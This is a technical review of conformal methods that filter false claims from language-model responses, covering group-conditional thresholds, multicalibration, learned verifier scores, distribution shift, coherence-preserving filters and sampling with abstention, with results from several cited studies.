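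A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups and require the guarantee only for groups that make up at least, for example, 10% of prompts. A crude way to achieve this is to set a stricter overall guarantee. If at most 2% of all responses fail, then at most 20% of the responses in any such group fail, even if every failure falls in that group. So a 98% guarantee overall gives an 80% guarantee for each of these groups. Barber and colleagues prove that for prediction intervals, no method can do much better if a group can be any set of cases. That includes strange groups, such as exactly those prompts on which the method fails.

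The developer has two remaining options. One is to assume that similar prompts have similar error rates, and so learn about a new prompt from similar ones. The other is to name the groups that matter in advance and ask for a guarantee within each.

### A separate threshold for each group

If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run the basic procedure once per group. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring false claims from nine labelled responses gave a threshold of 0.88 at an 80% target. Suppose the four lowest of those scores come from biographies of famous people and the other five from biographies of obscure ones.

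| Group | Values | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0, 0, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Obscure | 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.95 |

For a new response with claims scored 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, the single threshold keeps three claims. The separate thresholds keep all five if the subject is famous and only one if the subject is obscure. The same proof applies within each group, so biographies of obscure subjects meet the promised reliability, but they are shorter than under the single threshold.

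Guarantees for separate groups also require more labelled data, because each group needs its own labelled responses. Noh and colleagues tried 24 groups. Splitting 1,500 labelled responses evenly between them would give each group about 62. At an 80% target, a group's success rate would then have a standard deviation of about five percentage points across labelled samples. In their tests, each group's average rate was close to the target, but individual runs were unstable. Merging groups with similar score distributions into eight clusters made the results much steadier but introduced a small, persistent error in some groups.

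Overlapping groups are harder to handle. For example, Ylona Garcia is a singer and an actress, so the thresholds for singers and actresses would both apply to her. Using the stricter one preserves both guarantees but deletes more claims than necessary, and the excess grows with the number of groups.

### A threshold that depends on the prompt

Cherian and colleagues handle overlapping groups with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average. The threshold becomes a formula,

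$$q(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_d x_d,$$

where the features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ describe the prompt and response. A feature can be a measurement, such as length, or a 1 or 0 that records whether the prompt belongs to a group.

The regression finds the coefficients that minimise a total penalty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty grows by 0.8 for each unit by which a labelled response's value $r_i$ exceeds its threshold, and by 0.2 for each unit by which the threshold exceeds $r_i$. Because the penalty per unit is four times as large when the threshold is too low, the best fit leaves about one response in five above its threshold. If the formula contains only $\beta_0$, this reproduces the ordinary single threshold.

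The guarantee holds exactly only if the regression includes the new response, whose value is unknown. The method therefore gives it a trial value, refits the regression, and repeats this for other trial values. The final threshold is the highest trial value that does not exceed the threshold fitted with it. This step serves the same purpose as the $n+1$ in the basic formula.

Let $A$ be 1 if no false claim survives in the new response and 0 otherwise. With a small random adjustment to the threshold, the method guarantees that

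$$E\big[f(x)\,(A - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ that the formula could have produced. If one feature marks singers, $f$ can be 1 for singers and 0 for everyone else, and the equation then says that exactly 80% of filtered responses about singers contain no false claim. A second feature for actresses adds the same guarantee for them, and Garcia gets a single threshold. Requiring the equation for every conceivable $f$ would amount to a guarantee for each prompt, which is impossible, so the developer settles for a limited list of features. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) starts from the same compromise.

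Cherian and colleagues collected 8,516 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo and, as mentioned earlier, allowed up to three false claims in each. As features, they used the number of views of each person's Wikipedia page in January 2023, along with its square and cube. With the basic filter, the success rate varied with page views and was substantially lower for people with less-viewed pages, whom the model had probably read less about. With the new thresholds, it was close to the target in all five popularity bands, from under 100 views to over a million. The formula guarantees only certain averages weighted by page views, so the success rates within bands are an empirical finding. As in the small example, the method kept more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

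### Learning a better score

A conditional guarantee usually requires deleting more text, so Cherian and colleagues also looked for a score that would let the filter keep more. They used a weighted combination of four measures: how often the claim reappears in new responses, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the response, and the probability the model gives to a one-letter true/false verdict. They tuned the weights automatically to maximise the number of claims that survive.

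The search is awkward because changing the weights changes both the scores and the threshold. But only a few labelled responses determine the fitted threshold, the ones whose values lie exactly on the regression line. This makes it possible to calculate how a small change in the weights moves the threshold, and so which way to adjust the weights.

The search also has to use the conditional thresholds. In a simulation, an earlier method that optimised its score using only an average guarantee sometimes gave shorter prediction intervals, but they missed the true value very often in the most variable cases. The method had made the intervals too short in those cases, which an average guarantee allows.

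On medical questions with a 90% target, the learned combination kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for the reappearance score alone. The threshold depended on which of four collections the question came from, the lengths of the prompt and response, and the mean and spread of the claims' scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and also judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. Another language model had written many of the reference answers, and only 201 questions had references written by physicians. The guarantee therefore applies to GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, which may be wrong about whether a claim is true.

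### Letting the probability vary

GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a short answer when asked how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a 90% target probability of leaving no false claims deleted nearly all of it. Cherian and colleagues propose fixing the amount of text to keep and letting the probability vary. For this question, their method kept almost the whole answer and assigned it a 63% probability of containing no false claims.

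The method first learns which level $\alpha$ to use for each kind of prompt. It fits thresholds for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on one part of the labelled data. On another part, it finds the smallest $\alpha$ for each response such that at least 70% of the claims survive at that value and at every larger one. A regression predicts this $\alpha$ from the features, with predictions set high enough that about 85% of responses should keep at least 70% of their claims. The method then uses the predicted $\alpha$ for each response to set the final thresholds on fresh labelled data.

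On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and approximately matched how often the responses were free of false claims. The 50% minimum was partly a design choice, since $\alpha$ was capped at 0.5. If keeping 70% of a response's claims required a lower probability, the method would have removed more claims instead. Biographies were much harder, and the stated probability was seldom above 50% when the method was set to keep most of the text and allow no false claims.

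This reintroduces the calibrated probability that conformal filtering was supposed to make unnecessary, but it is now the probability that the whole response contains no false claim. Unlike a product of claim scores, it accounts for how errors tend to occur together. It can also be calibrated within groups. For example, among responses about one medical topic with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, between 70% and 80% should contain no false claim.

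That works only if the threshold formula includes features for the stated probability. In a simulation that left them out, the stated probabilities were right on average but had no relationship to the true ones, so a response labelled 85% was no more likely to be correct than one labelled 50%.

Noh and colleagues object that a varying probability is unsuitable for medicine or law, where users need a fixed, low error rate. When they set the method to keep about a quarter of the claims in biographies, only 72% of the filtered biographies were free of false claims. I think they are right about systems that publish automatically. But a doctor who sees "63%" next to an answer knows to check it, and may prefer that to an almost empty answer with a 90% guarantee.

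### Calibration within groups

People who want to read each claim's score as a probability face the same problem, and they have reached a similar solution. A verifier is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within each group $G$ on a chosen list:

$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p,\; x \in G) = p.$$

The groups can overlap, as they can in the regression above.

Liu and Wu (2024) tested how far ordinary calibration falls short of this in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write biographies of 8,541 people, and formed 77 overlapping groups from single attributes, such as gender, and pairs of attributes. The table shows the typical gap between score and truth, converted from squared errors, for Llama with scores from repeated sampling.

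| Scores | Typical gap, all claims | Typical gap, worst group | Brier score, all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 57 points | 65 points | 0.475 |
| After logistic calibration | 1.5 points | 24 points | 0.152 |
| After logistic calibration with group terms | 1.2 points | 8 points | 0.143 |

Logistic calibration made the scores look almost perfect overall but left them badly wrong for at least one group. Liu and Wu describe the worst group's error as about 263 times the overall error, but this is a ratio of squared errors, and the overall squared error is tiny. Without squaring, the worst group's typical gap is about 16 times the overall one, which is still large. Small groups make calibration error look larger than it is, but this can explain only a small part of the worst gap of 24 points, because the worst gap fell to 8 points when the calibration took the groups into account.

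The version with group terms is easy to build because it just adds one coefficient per group to the logistic regression. A claim's probability then depends on its score and on every group it belongs to. An alternative method repeatedly finds the combination of group and score level that contributes most to the error and sets the scores there to the observed share of true claims, until it stops finding improvements.

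Ordinary recalibration can't reorder claims, but both of these methods can. Two claims scored 0.8 may end up at 0.9 and 0.6 because one is about a head of state and the other about a local politician. This explains how the Brier score for all claims could improve too. A filter could also use the new order to keep more true claims.

Liu and Wu also tested conformal filters on the same biographies. The basic filter met its target overall, but its success rate within groups missed the target by an average of up to ten percentage points. Filters that used group information did better with every model and score, though the improvement was smaller than for calibration.

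### Two newer filters

Noh and colleagues' filter, MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference, February 2026), goes back to separate thresholds for a few groups that don't overlap. It multiplies claim scores, as described earlier, and gets the scores from three verifiers: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. For each group, it weights the verifiers so that as few false claims as possible pass a cut-off that keeps a set share of the true ones. It then sets the group's threshold using other labelled responses.

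In one test, Noh and colleagues sorted medical answers into three groups by a risk index. Long answers, numbers and words such as "always" raise the index, and phrases such as "according to" lower it. Each cell of the table gives the share of responses with no false claim (the target was 80%), followed by the share of claims kept.

| Filter | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
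| Basic filter | 84%, 7% | 83%, 6% | 73%, 6% |
| Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | 83%, 68% | 81%, 66% | 78%, 43% |
| MACI with the same score as the other two | 82%, 70% | 81%, 71% | 81%, 58% |
| MACI with three verifiers | 79%, 78% | 79%, 70% | 80%, 64% |

The third row shows the effect of the filter's design apart from the quality of its scores. With the same score, MACI kept only slightly more text than the regression method in the low-risk group but 15 percentage points more in the high-risk group, where it also met the target. The extra verifiers helped in the low-risk and high-risk groups but not in the middle one.

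The comparison with the basic filter is less reliable. The basic filter kept only 6% of claims here, but in Cherian and colleagues' experiment on the same medical questions, a filter using the same kind of score kept 24% at a stricter target. On a third, expert-labelled dataset, neither of the older filters met a 95% target even on average. The basic filter reached 91% and the regression method 85%. Both methods are guaranteed to meet the target on average, so the implementations were probably faulty, perhaps in how they treated claims tied for the top score.

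Rubashevskii and colleagues (April 2026) adjust the filter to each prompt instead of using named groups. They convert the prompt into a vector of 32 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict from the vector how strict the filter needs to be. The filter divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then applies one conformal cut-off to the adjusted scores. How well the method works within groups depends on similar prompts having similar error rates. The average guarantee, which is the only formal guarantee the method offers, holds even if the network's predictions are poor.

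They tested it on 300 texts in each of the eight categories, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. The table shows the average distance between a category's success rate and the 80% target.

| Method | Needs to know the category? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic filter | No | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | No | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Cherian and colleagues | Yes | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
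| Separate thresholds | Yes | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |

The success rate for Gemma's texts about artworks rose from 65% to 81%. The filter deleted about as much text in total as the basic filter, but more of it came from the difficult categories.

These results are averages over 100 random splits of the data, but a developer has only one labelled sample. In individual splits, a category's success rate typically varied by five or six points around its average with the new method, compared with three or four with the basic filter. For Mistral's texts about cities, where the basic filter was already within a point of the target, the new method mostly added variation. The tests also used scores that need token probabilities. The rescaling would work with a black-box score, but nobody has shown how well.

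### Differences that the groups miss

A guarantee for named groups covers only the groups someone thought to name. When Noh and colleagues sorted the biographies by their risk index instead of page views, the basic filter scored 81% in all three groups. A developer who checked only that index would have concluded that the average guarantee held for everyone, although the same filter scored 74% for the least-viewed people.

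Confidence scores that are calibrated for a group of answers can still be miscalibrated for subgroups within it. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, calibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B's answers by topic. Among computer-security answers scored between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

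They therefore had a language model answer a set of questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier step, and used the answers to define extra groups. Adding these to the topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question-answering benchmarks. The reasoning groups alone also improved calibration across topics compared with ordinary calibration. The method needs features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors, but the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The method also needs access to that reasoning, which a black-box interface may not provide.

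## How much text survives, and what happens when the data change

The strongest objection to conformal filtering is that a filter can satisfy any conformal guarantee by deleting every claim, while one that keeps some claims satisfies it only as long as new responses resemble the labelled ones. A developer who promises that 95% of responses contain no false claim may deliver mostly empty responses, or may deliver useful text but break the promise when users start asking about something else. Chen and colleagues found both problems in their tests.

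### Measuring what is left

Suppose a share $F$ of all filtered responses contain no false claim, and a share $N$ still contain some text. Among the responses with text, the share with no false claim is

$$1 - \frac{1-F}{N}.$$

With $F = 0.9$, the success rate among non-empty responses is 80% if half of the responses keep some text and 0% if only a tenth do. Chen and colleagues therefore report both this rate and $N$, which they call the non-empty rate.

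Text can also survive filtering but be useless, like a biography reduced to its subject's nationality. To detect this, researchers had a language model, gpt-5-nano, judge whether each response contained enough correct information to answer the question. They call the share that passes "sufficient correctness". A conditional version divides the number of responses that pass after filtering by the number that passed before. If 60 of 100 responses pass before filtering and 45 pass afterwards, the two measures are 45% and 75%. The second is more informative about the filter because it excludes responses that were already inadequate.

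The conditional measure cannot be lower than the other, because it divides the same number by 60 instead of 100. It was consistently at least as high, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content. But a filter that ruined 54 of the 60 good responses would produce the same pattern, scoring 10% on the conditional measure and 6% on the other. Only the size of the conditional measure shows how much useful content the filter preserves.

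The prompts in the experiments were requests for biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 real search queries. Each prompt came with a reference text that contained the answer or enough information to work it out. For biographies this was the person's Wikipedia page, and for mathematics it was background knowledge that gpt-5-nano wrote. The study therefore leaves out search failures, which would make a real system worse. Thirteen open models, with between 135 million and 117 billion parameters, wrote or scored the responses.

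gpt-5-nano also labelled the claims. On a sample of 200, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other only 73% of the time. That makes it about as good a labeller as either student, but the success rates in the study are still rates by gpt-5-nano's standard.

At strict targets, every scoring method kept only a small share of the true claims in biographies, and many responses were left empty. Giving the generator the reference text helped more than any change to the filter could, because a filter can only delete claims. On biographies of little-known people, Qwen3-4B with the reference text produced sufficient responses about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

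### Small verifiers

A larger verifier did not reliably keep more text. Bigger models did better in the Llama family, but size made no consistent difference in the SmolLM2 family, and bigger models were sometimes worse in the Qwen3 family. At a 95% target, Qwen3-0.6B preserved useful answers as well as Qwen3-32B on all three kinds of prompt.

The prompt mattered more. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, probably because yes/no verdicts give many claims the same score, so a threshold has to keep or delete them all together. Averaging five runs and showing the verifier the reference text also helped. Asking the verifier to reason step by step or highlight evidence did not reliably help.

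On biographies, a small entailment model (a 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa trained to judge whether a document supports a statement) matched or beat the language-model scorers. Chen and colleagues say it needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but their estimates for a single 2,000-token call give a ratio of only 29. Averaging five runs of the language model for every claim would raise the ratio to about 147.

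The advantage did not extend to mathematics, where language-model scorers kept more true claims and left fewer responses empty. Checking a step in a calculation takes more than finding a sentence that supports it. *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, a 2025 workshop paper, also found that language-model scores based on the reference text generally kept more true claims than entailment scores. But entailment scores let through the smallest share of false claims when the researchers added some. The two studies don't establish that either kind of verifier is better in general, but an entailment model needs so little compute that a developer can easily try both on held-out labelled responses.

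### Labelled claims from another model

Labelling is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse someone else's labelled sample. Chen and colleagues tried this by using 50 labelled GPT-4 responses from Mohri and Hashimoto's study to set thresholds for much smaller open models. For comparison, they also set thresholds using 50 of each model's own responses.

With the borrowed sample, the success rate often fell below the target, especially at strict targets, and it fell far below in mathematics. Some entailment scorers still met the target when Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, but they kept few true claims. The entailment scorers did worse when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the responses, so their apparent robustness depended on which model wrote them.

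The experiment changed more than the generator. GPT-4 had answered from memory and people had labelled its claims, whereas the new models had reference texts and gpt-5-nano labelled their claims. The results are good evidence that borrowing a labelled sample is unsafe, but they can't show which of these differences caused them. The small samples also add noise, since even a perfectly matched sample of 50 responses gives a success rate with a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points at an 80% target.

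### Inserted false claims

In another test, Chen and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary responses, then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new responses with false ones. gpt-5-nano wrote each replacement by altering a true claim, for example by changing a date slightly. The researchers then asked the model whether it might have made that mistake itself, and generated a new replacement if it answered no.

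The success rate dropped sharply as the share of replaced claims rose, and in mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%. A calculation shows why replacing a few claims does so much harm. Suppose a filter leaves 90% of responses free of false claims, and then two of the 20 true claims in each response are replaced with false ones. If each replacement has a 20% chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance that the filter removes both is $0.8^2$, or 64%, and the success rate falls to about 58%.

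This was a stress test with errors selected for plausibility, so it doesn't show how often a filter fails in ordinary use. But ordinary changes can have a similar effect. A generator may repeat misinformation from a retrieved document, or a better generator may stop making obvious mistakes and make only convincing ones.

One remedy is to put similar false claims in the labelled sample. Chen and colleagues fixed the share of replacements in the new responses at 25% and varied it in the labelled ones. With 10% in the labelled responses, the success rate stayed well below the target. With 25%, it rose to the target, as the theory predicts, because the labelled and new responses were exchangeable again. With 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

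The cost was many more empty responses, particularly in mathematics. The nine labelled responses used earlier, with a threshold of 0.88, show how this happens. Suppose the developer inserts a false claim scored 0.96 into one of the two responses that had no false claims, and another scored 0.98 into the other. The values become

$$0.35,\; 0.50,\; 0.62,\; 0.70,\; 0.81,\; 0.88,\; 0.95,\; 0.96,\; 0.98,$$

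and the threshold, still the eighth value, rises to 0.96. Any response whose best claim scores 0.95 is now empty, even if all its claims are true. The developer also has to guess how many false claims to insert, since nobody knows the share in future responses.

### What a black-box verifier has to get right

Setting a threshold for a black-box verifier doesn't require calibrated scores, but the filter is useful only if the scores separate true claims from false ones. The remedy for inserted claims left so many responses empty because the verifiers' scores often didn't separate those claims from true ones, and no choice of threshold can fix that.

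Once the threshold is set, however, the scores have to stay on the same scale. Suppose a provider updates the model behind an interface and every score moves halfway to 1. The claims keep the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the old threshold of 0.88 now lets through every claim that used to score above 0.76. A false claim would then survive in three of the original nine responses, up from one.

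If the new version instead multiplies every score by 0.9, a claim that previously scored 0.97 now scores 0.873, and the filter deletes it. The success rate doesn't fall, so a developer who monitors only false claims will not notice that the filter has deleted most of the text. Scoring claims by their rank within a response would prevent both problems, but the filter would delete more claims.

Such changes are a realistic risk because Claude Opus 4.7's verdicts on the same citations changed considerably between May and September 2026. Nobody seems to have documented an update breaking a conformal threshold. The closest evidence is the experiment with GPT-4's responses. Chen and colleagues conclude from it that the labelled sample must come from the generator and scorer the system will use.

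The work needed to recover depends on which model changed. If only the verifier changed, the old labels are still correct, so the developer can run the new verifier on the stored claims and calculate a new threshold without any human work. Running the verifier on a fixed sample every week would also reveal the change. If the generator changed, the stored responses no longer represent what users see, and people have to label new ones. When scores come from repeated sampling, a change to the generator affects both the responses and the scores, because the generator produces both.

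Whatever its accuracy, a small entailment model has the advantage that the developer can keep a copy and run it unchanged for years, so only the generator can change without notice.

### Adjusting the threshold as prompts change

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, adjust the threshold continuously as the mix of prompts changes, without needing labels for new responses. The idea is to give more weight to the labelled responses that resemble current ones. If $r_i$ is the highest score of a false claim in labelled response $i$ and $w_i$ is the response's weight, the threshold $q$ is the lowest value for which

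$$\sum_{i:\, r_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\Big(w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\Big).$$

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. In the example with nine responses, the four lowest values came from biographies of famous people and the other five from biographies of obscure ones. Suppose obscure subjects become three times as common relative to famous ones, and the new response is about an obscure person. Responses about famous people keep a weight of 1, and those about obscure people, including the new one, get a weight of 3, for a total of 22. The accumulated weight must reach 80% of this total, or 17.6. The accumulated weight is 16 at 0.88 and 19 at 0.95, so the threshold rises from 0.88 to 0.95.

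The correct weight for a given kind of text is how common it is now divided by how common it was in the labelled sample. Hu and colleagues estimate this ratio with a logistic model that they update after every prompt. Since nobody knows how fast the prompts will change, they run several versions that restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps, and combine them according to how well each has performed.

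They tested the method with a 90% target on medical answers and biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over 2,000 steps, they gradually shifted the prompts towards ones with longer answers or towards people with less-viewed Wikipedia pages. Each cell gives the share of responses that met the factuality standard, followed by the share of claims kept.

| Filter | Medical answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
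| Basic filter | 81%, 91% | 88%, 78% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 94%, 39% | 72%, 91% |
| Hu and colleagues | 90%, 72% | 90%, 75% |

The new method was closest to the target in both cases, and three other patterns of change gave similar results. The baseline results are puzzling, though. Cherian and colleagues' thresholds take page views into account, so a shift in page views should not have cut their success rate to 72%. The basic filter kept 91% of medical claims here, but filters with the same target kept 24% to 39% in Cherian and colleagues' own study of the same questions. The comparison is probably better evidence of whether the weighting works than of how much text users should expect.

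Hu and colleagues also tested 1,450 real prompts from ChatGPT users, using the earlier half as the labelled sample. Their filter fell short of the target for the first 50 steps and came close to it after about 150. The basic filter stayed below the target.

An older method, adaptive conformal inference, tightens the filter after each failure and loosens it after each success. It needs a true label for every response soon after filtering, which is rarely possible for long texts. It is also sensitive to the size of each adjustment. On the medical answers, increasing this step size from 0.0005 to 0.01 raised the success rate from 88% to 99% but cut the share of claims kept from 75% to 13%.

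Weighting drops the assumption that labelled and new responses are exchangeable. It assumes instead that the same text is as likely to be true as before, and that no kind of new text is vastly more common than it was in the labelled sample. The guarantee is also weaker. It covers the average over a long run of prompts, so the error rate can still be high for a week, and it becomes exact only as the run and the labelled sample grow. The theorem gives an error term of about $(V/T)^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the total amount of change over $T$ steps, but its proof establishes only the slower rate of $(V/T)^{1/3}$.

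These assumptions are much more plausible when users ask about different subjects than when the model changes. Weights can make obscure subjects count for more, but they can't supply examples of a mistake that the old generator never made. In practice, the weights also depend on summary features of the text, such as its length. If a new generator's answers match the old ones on those features but contain more errors, the weights will not change and the filter will be too lenient.

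### Keeping steps that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time is especially harmful to reasoning. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* gives the example of a problem about points on a straight line. The solution calculates the slope in two ways, sets the results equal and solves for an unknown. The ordinary filter deleted the second calculation but kept the sentence "Setting these equal gives", which no longer made sense.

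The study requires each surviving claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge, which is stricter than the usual requirement that every surviving claim be true. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the steps it depends on. For every possible threshold, the filter removes the risky steps and then any step that depends on a removed one. This produces a short list of candidate solutions, ranging from an empty text to the full text. The conformal procedure then works on these candidates instead of on single claims.

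On mathematics problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims while meeting the stricter standard 90% of the time, and nearly 90% of the claims while meeting it 85% of the time. A simpler method runs the ordinary filter first and then deletes any steps that have lost their support. It also produces coherent text, but it can exceed the target and so delete more than necessary.

Coherent text can still be incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. The benefit of coherence appeared when the researchers gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps.

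| Target | Error rate with no filtered solution | After completing ordinary filtered solutions | After completing coherent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 90% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 85% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

The completed solutions contain new text, so the conformal guarantee doesn't cover them.

This approach doesn't assume that people can judge each claim by itself, but it does depend on the graph. A bad graph doesn't invalidate the guarantee, provided that people label the candidate solutions directly, but it can make the filter delete too much. The approach also needs text with a clear logical order. When the researchers tried to produce graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained cycles, so the approach is unlikely to help with the orphaned claims about TV programmes in Ylona Garcia's biography. It still requires exchangeability, so the guarantee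 no longer applies when the data change.

### Sampling new responses instead of deleting claims

Another way to avoid damaged text is to generate several complete responses and publish one that scores well. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a conformal method. The generator writes 20 responses to a prompt, and a verifier scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. A response's score is the product of its claims' scores. The system then picks at random from the responses that score above a threshold.

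The system also needs a way out when none is acceptable, so it can abstain. If $a$ of the $M$ responses are acceptable, the probability of abstaining is

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)\,a/M},$$

where $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses in advance. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and 20 responses, the system abstains 10% of the time if all are acceptable, 31% if five are and 69% if only one is. It always abstains if none are.

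To set the threshold, the developer labels all 20 responses to each prompt in the labelled sample and works out how often the system would publish a response with a false claim. This error rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, so Emmenegger and colleagues apply conformal risk control with the worst-case replacement described earlier. They found that the replacement made the method only slightly more conservative.

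They tested the new method on biographies of 682 subjects and on 500 mathematics problems, with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, GPT-4o as the verifier and GPT-5.4 as the labeller. Both this method and ordinary filtering met their targets. In mathematics, however, filtering left a very high share of solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above, because deleting a step usually breaks a solution. The new method chooses among whole solutions, which favours the ones that work, and the solutions it published became more likely to reach the correct answer as the target rose.

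The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4, which also judged quality, rated the biographies that the new method published as more complete and helpful than filtered ones at strict targets. But when the average included abstentions, filtering scored higher, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal. The new method's published biographies were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than the nonempty filtered ones. If a model has learned little about a person, all 20 of its attempts may be inaccurate, and then the only safe response is to abstain.

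Replacing GPT-4o's stated ratings with token probabilities preserved the guarantee and made little difference to the quality of the published text. If the scores were calibrated, meaning that each gave the true probability that its claim was correct given the earlier claims, a developer could set the threshold to $1-\alpha$ without any labels.

This method lets a system do more than delete from a single response, but it assumes that the generator produces an acceptable response reasonably often, and it forces some abstentions even on easy questions. The guarantee is exact when the system picks from a fixed set of responses, as in the experiments. If the system keeps generating until a response passes, the guarantee is only approximate, though it improves with more labelled responses per prompt. With small $\beta$ and a limit of 50 attempts, the method could miss strict targets if the system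 published a false response whenever it ran out of attempts, but it met them if the system abstained instead.

The method works with a black-box generator because it needs only text and scores, but it requires far more labels. The biographies used 632 labelled prompts with 20 responses each, or 12,640 texts to check, so a model did the labelling. The method also assumes that labelled and new prompts are exchangeable and that the generator stays the same. If the provider replaces the generator, the developer has to collect and label all 12,640 texts again.
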